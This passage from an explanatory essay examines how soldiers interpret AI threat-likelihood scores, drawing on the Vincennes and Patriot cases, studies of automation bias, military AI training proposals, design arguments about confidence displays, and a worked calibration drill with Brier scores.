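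Without the recordings, the inquiry might well have reached the wrong conclusion. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's claim that the aircraft was descending, and the first official account repeated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual corridor, and all three details were wrong. Some crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only as it fell into the sea after the missiles hit it. They may have sincerely believed what they reported, which is a reason to be careful with accounts from Gaza or Ukraine that nobody can check against a recording.

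Militaries also often don't learn whom they have hit. Soon after the shooting, the crew of the Vincennes reported destroying an F-14, and their headquarters reported a confirmed kill. More than seven hours later, headquarters still called the aircraft a "probable F-14", while noting that Iran Air 655 was overdue. A missing airliner soon attracts attention, but if a strike kills three herders on a remote trail, the first report may never be corrected.

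Fair comparisons are also rare in war. Nobody can rerun the Tornado's flight with a Patriot crew that sees no missile symbol on its screen. When an army introduces new software, it may also change its weapons, staff and orders, so a change in civilian deaths can't be attributed to the software alone. Small numbers also make the results uncertain. If the 11 Patriot engagements were a random sample, the true share of friendly targets could be anywhere between about 2 and 52 percent.

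Finally, investigators mostly study disasters. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but no aircraft was lost, and the Army came away more confident in the system. Suppose crews follow a machine's identification 910 times and are wrong 10 times, and overrule it 55 times and are wrong 5 times. They are wrong about 1 percent of the time when they follow the machine and 9 percent of the time when they overrule it. Investigators who looked only at the 15 disasters would see that crews followed the machine in 10 and overruled it in 5, and might conclude that following it was the greater danger. With different totals, the same 15 disasters could come from crews who were wrong more often when they followed the machine.

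## Can training and staffing make soldiers better users of such scores?

Training and staffing can probably help soldiers use such scores better, but most of the evidence is indirect. In the studies of cadets, trainee officers and radiologists, everyone got the same briefing or practice, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

Eichler and Thompson wrote their essay about the soldier with the tablet partly to argue for better training. In their experience, US government operators get a highly technical manual and little teaching about how the software works. They compare this to putting a pilot in an unfamiliar cockpit and telling him only that the trees shrink when he pulls back on the controls. A pilot can also take hard questions to an experienced mechanic, but a soldier usually has nobody in his unit to ask because contractors build and maintain most military software.

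Their War on the Rocks essay makes four proposals. Soldiers would take basic classes in statistics and the psychology of bias, and learn roughly how the software reaches its output. Units would get "application translators", officers or sergeants who know enough computer science and statistics to fix problems, teach their colleagues and talk to developers. The fourth is the permanent channel for sending operators' findings to developers. The essay supports these ideas with its authors' experience, the misread election forecast of 2016 and a comparison with hedge funds, where performance coaches review portfolio managers' biases during winning and losing streaks, but it doesn't cite an experiment.

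### What armed forces have adopted

Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which urges states to train personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limits and to reduce automation bias. The passage they quote does not include a syllabus for this training.

Some officers now take classes close to the first two proposals. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* describes an elective on how AI is built and trained. It opened with a question about how many of the students knew how their rifle worked. Soldiers need more than that knowledge to shoot accurately. They also have to zero the rifle by firing at a known target, seeing where the rounds land and adjusting the sights. The equivalent for a threat-likelihood score is to compare many scores with known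 outcomes.

Public accounts do not make clear whether any unit has a translator of the kind the essay describes, or a permanent channel to developers. The developers of AiTR have tried their software with an operational unit, which lets soldiers comment on it, but only during the trial. More generally, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the US military's use of AI is growing but still faces wide-ranging barriers.

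### What West Point teaches

West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a foundation course, AI105, on applying AI in operations, and a core course, CY305, in which cadets use generative AI for hands-on projects. Cadets who want more can take the *Artificial Intelligence Minor*. The academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year.

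These descriptions are mostly about using AI. CY305 aims to build future leaders' confidence, but soldiers sometimes need less confidence in the machine to interpret its scores well. Cadets may also leave without much technical knowledge. In Kahn's study, only 33 of the 236 cadets answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, although their average score was nearly twice the civilians'.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians did, and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits their training in its headline. The study can't show that training made the difference, because West Point selects its students, and those who get in may have been harder to mislead before their first class. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, while AI tools were spreading quickly. Of the 529 cadets invited,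 45 percent completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and those who did may have been more motivated than the rest.

Kahn and colleagues found no clear sign that people who knew more about AI followed wrong advice less often, as would be expected if AI classes had made the difference. They acknowledge that they can't prove what caused the difference. Testing the same cadets before and after a course, or choosing by lottery who takes it first, would be much more informative. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

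Classes can also teach the wrong lesson if they use inaccurate examples. Kahn and colleagues repeat the mistaken story that the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Students taught this version would conclude that the crew should have trusted Aegis. The more useful lesson is that the adviser should have checked the altitude on his own console.

### Classes, practice and visible mistakes

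A class on probability could at least prepare soldiers for misleading streaks. Suppose 100 platoons each meet three groups, and a well-calibrated model gives every group a 59 percent chance of being hostile. In about seven platoons, all three groups will be harmless (0.41³ ≈ 0.07), and the soldiers may well decide that the software is useless. In about 21 platoons, all three will be hostile, and the soldiers may start to treat 59 percent as a certainty. Eichler and Thompson expect operators to lose trust when a model seems to get things wrong, but a soldier who has worked through this example has less reason to.

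However, a little teaching could do harm. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in which automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. If that pattern is causal, a one-hour class might leave a soldier more willing to follow wrong advice than no class would.

Explaining roughly how the software works may not be enough either. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had studied their software's accuracy and still used its percentages badly, though they might have done worse without that preparation. The most useful explanation for the soldier would be that the score already accounts for the men's clothes, so he shouldn't count them again.

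Practice with immediate feedback is easy to provide. Kahn's participants had five such rounds before any adviser was involved, with feedback on their own identifications, which could teach them to recognise aircraft but not how often the adviser was right. Their performance in these rounds didn't clearly predict whether they followed wrong advice later. To calibrate a soldier's trust, trainers would have to show him the advice about a group of men, let him decide, and then tell him who the men were. Kahn's participants took the survey only once, in a median of 12 minutes, so the study can't show how long any benefit of practice lasts.

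Some evidence supports letting people see a machine fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice significantly more often when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. But the Australian trainees stopped trusting their labels after the first visible mistake. A demonstration of failure should therefore also show how often the machine fails.

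A short demonstration has too few cases to reliably show a soldier a detector's mistakes. If the detector is right 90 percent of the time, a soldier who practises on ten cases has a 35 percent chance of seeing no mistake. He needs 29 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Trainers could add mistakes to save time, but they would have to tell him, or he would think the detector is less accurate than it is.

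Showing him that a score is badly calibrated would take longer still, because no single outcome can prove it wrong.

### What a translator could do

A translator could do several jobs that a soldier on patrol doesn't have the time or data to do. He could correct scores for the local base rate before the patrol leaves, find out which inputs the software uses, warn everyone when an update changes them, and combine the records of many patrols. These are stronger reasons to have a translator than the comparison with hedge funds, where a portfolio manager soon learns whether he made money. An army often never learns who the people on a trail were, so a translator would have much less feedback to use in coaching.

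If the translator entered the wrong base rate, every soldier in the unit would see the wrong probability. With video evidence of 1.44 to 1, a base rate of 1 in 20 gives a probability of 7 percent, but wrongly entering 1 in 5 would give 26 percent. Someone outside the unit should therefore check the base rate, and the tablet should display it.

Sending findings to developers helps only if someone acts on them, and Patriot's classification problems persisted after tests revealed them. An operator's report needs a person responsible for answering it by a set date.

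### Is this a training problem at all?

In *Military AI*, a 2026 essay, Oktenli argues that training is the wrong place to start. When an operator approves a recommendation because of a confidence score he can't interpret, the record shows a human decision, but in practice the machine made it. Nobody chose to hand over that authority to the machine. In Oktenli's view, the people who build a system decide who holds authority when they decide how to present its confidence to the user, and treating the problem as user psychology hides this choice.

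He proposes that whenever software shows its confidence as a number, it should also show the range of situations in which developers validated the software, and whether the present case falls inside that range. If the case falls outside, or if calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, the system should automatically lose authority to act on its own. An army could write these requirements into a contract and audit compliance, but an auditor could not check compliance with an instruction to "trust the machine appropriately."

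The soldier's tablet only advises, so it has no authority to take away. The nearest equivalent would be to remove "coordinate a strike" from the menu. With a threshold of 95 percent, the three men's score of 59 would remove that option, which seems right while they are walking along a trail a kilometre away. But the soldier might need the option urgently if they opened fire, so the design would need an override, and he would need training in when to use it.

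A range warning would help even if it were imperfect. Suppose 1,000 groups get a score of 59 percent. Of these, 800 resemble groups in the training data, and 59 percent of them are hostile. The other 200 are unfamiliar, and only 20 percent of them are hostile. The warning appears for 70 percent of the unfamiliar groups and 10 percent of the familiar ones. Without the warning, a soldier would see a score of 59 percent for every group, though only 51 percent of them are hostile. Of the groups with a warning, 34 percent are hostile, compared with 56 percent of the rest. A soldier who had been taught what the warning meant would know when to rely less on the score.

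However, the warning would miss some of the most serious errors. If the men look exactly like people in the training data but fighters are much rarer in this valley than in that data, the video contains nothing unfamiliar. The tablet would show the case as within range, even though it gave a score of 59 percent when the correct figure was 7 percent.

Oktenli also describes confidence as a measure of how well the input matches patterns the system has seen before. If it were, unfamiliar cases would score low, and his main worry would not arise. But the surveyors with tripods in the earlier example got 59 percent for "fighter" although they matched neither fighters nor herders.

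Oktenli plausibly claims that no training reliably calibrates people to a number whose meaning changes with context, but he doesn't name the studies he relies on. The evidence for better displays is mixed. Neyedli's participants relied on an aid more appropriately when its answer included its reliability, while Gardony's bars and dots didn't clearly reduce soldiers' errors. Kahn and colleagues support Oktenli on one point, that an army is at fault if its procedures tell soldiers to trust software more than the software's accuracy warrants. Training individual soldiers won't correct those procedures.

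### The Army War College's answer

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, wants both better design and better-trained soldiers. It makes four recommendations:

- The Army should judge a system by how well its output suits human reasoning and the situation, as well as by its predictive accuracy.
- Operators, developers and the institutions responsible should keep checking together whether the system still matches conditions on the ground.
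- Designers should mark the decisions at which a person has to intervene.
- The Army should develop measures of this "fit", which could include how often the software's input falls outside its training data.

Oktenli's range warning would depend on the last of these measures. Pfaff also wants soldiers to learn to move between experience and probabilities and to notice when a model no longer suits its surroundings.

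The recommendations rest largely on philosophy, Army doctrine and four years of watching the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting. Pfaff cites a report that AI let the corps' fire support staff do with 20 people what had needed far more in the Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues put the earlier number at over 2,000. These figures don't show whether the smaller staff chose the right targets.

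Pfaff accepts past reliability as a test for software that identifies objects, because someone can check whether a tank was a tank. He thinks this test fails for predictions of enemy intent, which he calls mysteries as opposed to puzzles. The 59 percent score falls between the two. The men either belong to an armed group or they don't, even if the soldier never learns which, so an army that verified enough cases could still test the score's reliability. What the men will do when they see the platoon is closer to a mystery.

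*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) compares good-enough trust to hunting, where a predator needs to catch only enough prey to survive. This is a poor standard for a strike because the predator goes hungry when it misses, whereas a platoon could survive a whole campaign while killing harmless people by mistake, and any measure of fit has to count those deaths.

Both works also repeat an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that systems more prone to failure are typically safer because people watch them more closely. For that to be true, operators of the less reliable system would have to catch a far larger share of its mistakes. If a machine makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases and its operators catch 10 percent of them, 18 get through. If another machine makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, its operators would have to catch 91 percent of them to let only 18 through.

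### A drill with a logbook

A patrol can practise with scores much as it zeroes a rifle. The drill works best in an exercise or with recorded videos of role players, because armies seldom learn who real strangers were. For each group, the soldier first writes down his own estimate, then looks at the score and writes a final estimate. The trainer then tells him who the group were. An invented log of five groups might look like this:

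| Group | Own first estimate | Score | Final estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 59% | 26% | Harmless |
| B | 70% | 59% | 85% | Hostile |
| C | 50% | 20% | 35% | Harmless |
| D | 40% | 75% | 60% | Hostile |
| E | 10% | 40% | 15% | Harmless |
| **Brier score** | **0.150** | **0.156** | **0.079** | |

The Brier score in the last row is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting hostile as 1 and harmless as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50 percent would get 0.25. Here the soldier's final estimates scored better than both his first estimates and the software's. If his final estimates had scored worse than the software's, he would have done better using the software's estimates unchanged.

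Five groups are far too few to settle this. If group A had been hostile, the software would have scored 0.120 and his final estimates 0.175, and he would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

The log can also show whether 59 percent means 59 percent. Suppose the true share of hostile groups at that score is either 59 or 40 percent. Each hostile group multiplies the odds in favour of 59 by 0.59 / 0.40, or 1.48, and each harmless one multiplies them by 0.41 / 0.60, or 0.68. The two nearly cancel, so the patrol can use a simple rule: decide on 59 if at least half the groups were hostile, and on 40 otherwise. The rule goes wrong this often:

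| Groups with a score of about 59% | True share is 59%, patrol decides on 40% | True share is 40%, patrol decides on 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 37% |
| 20 | 15% | 24% |
| 40 | 9% | 13% |
| 80 | 4% | 4% |
| 160 | 1% | 1% |

It takes about 80 verified groups to tell a hostile rate of 59 percent from one of 40 percent with no more than a one-in-twenty chance of error. If six of ten groups were hostile, the evidence would favour 59 percent over 40 percent by only 2.2 to 1, compared with about 300 to 1 if 47 of 80 were hostile.

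Only groups with scores close to 59 count towards the 80. If a platoon meets 20 groups a day in an exercise and a tenth of them score about 59, it needs 40 days. Ten platoons that combine their logs need four days, which is a practical reason to give a translator the job. With recorded videos, one soldier could get through 80 such groups in an afternoon. The mix of fighters and farmers in the videos should match the place where he is going, because a score of 59 may mean something different where the mix is different. If an update changes how the software calculates scores, the count has to start again.
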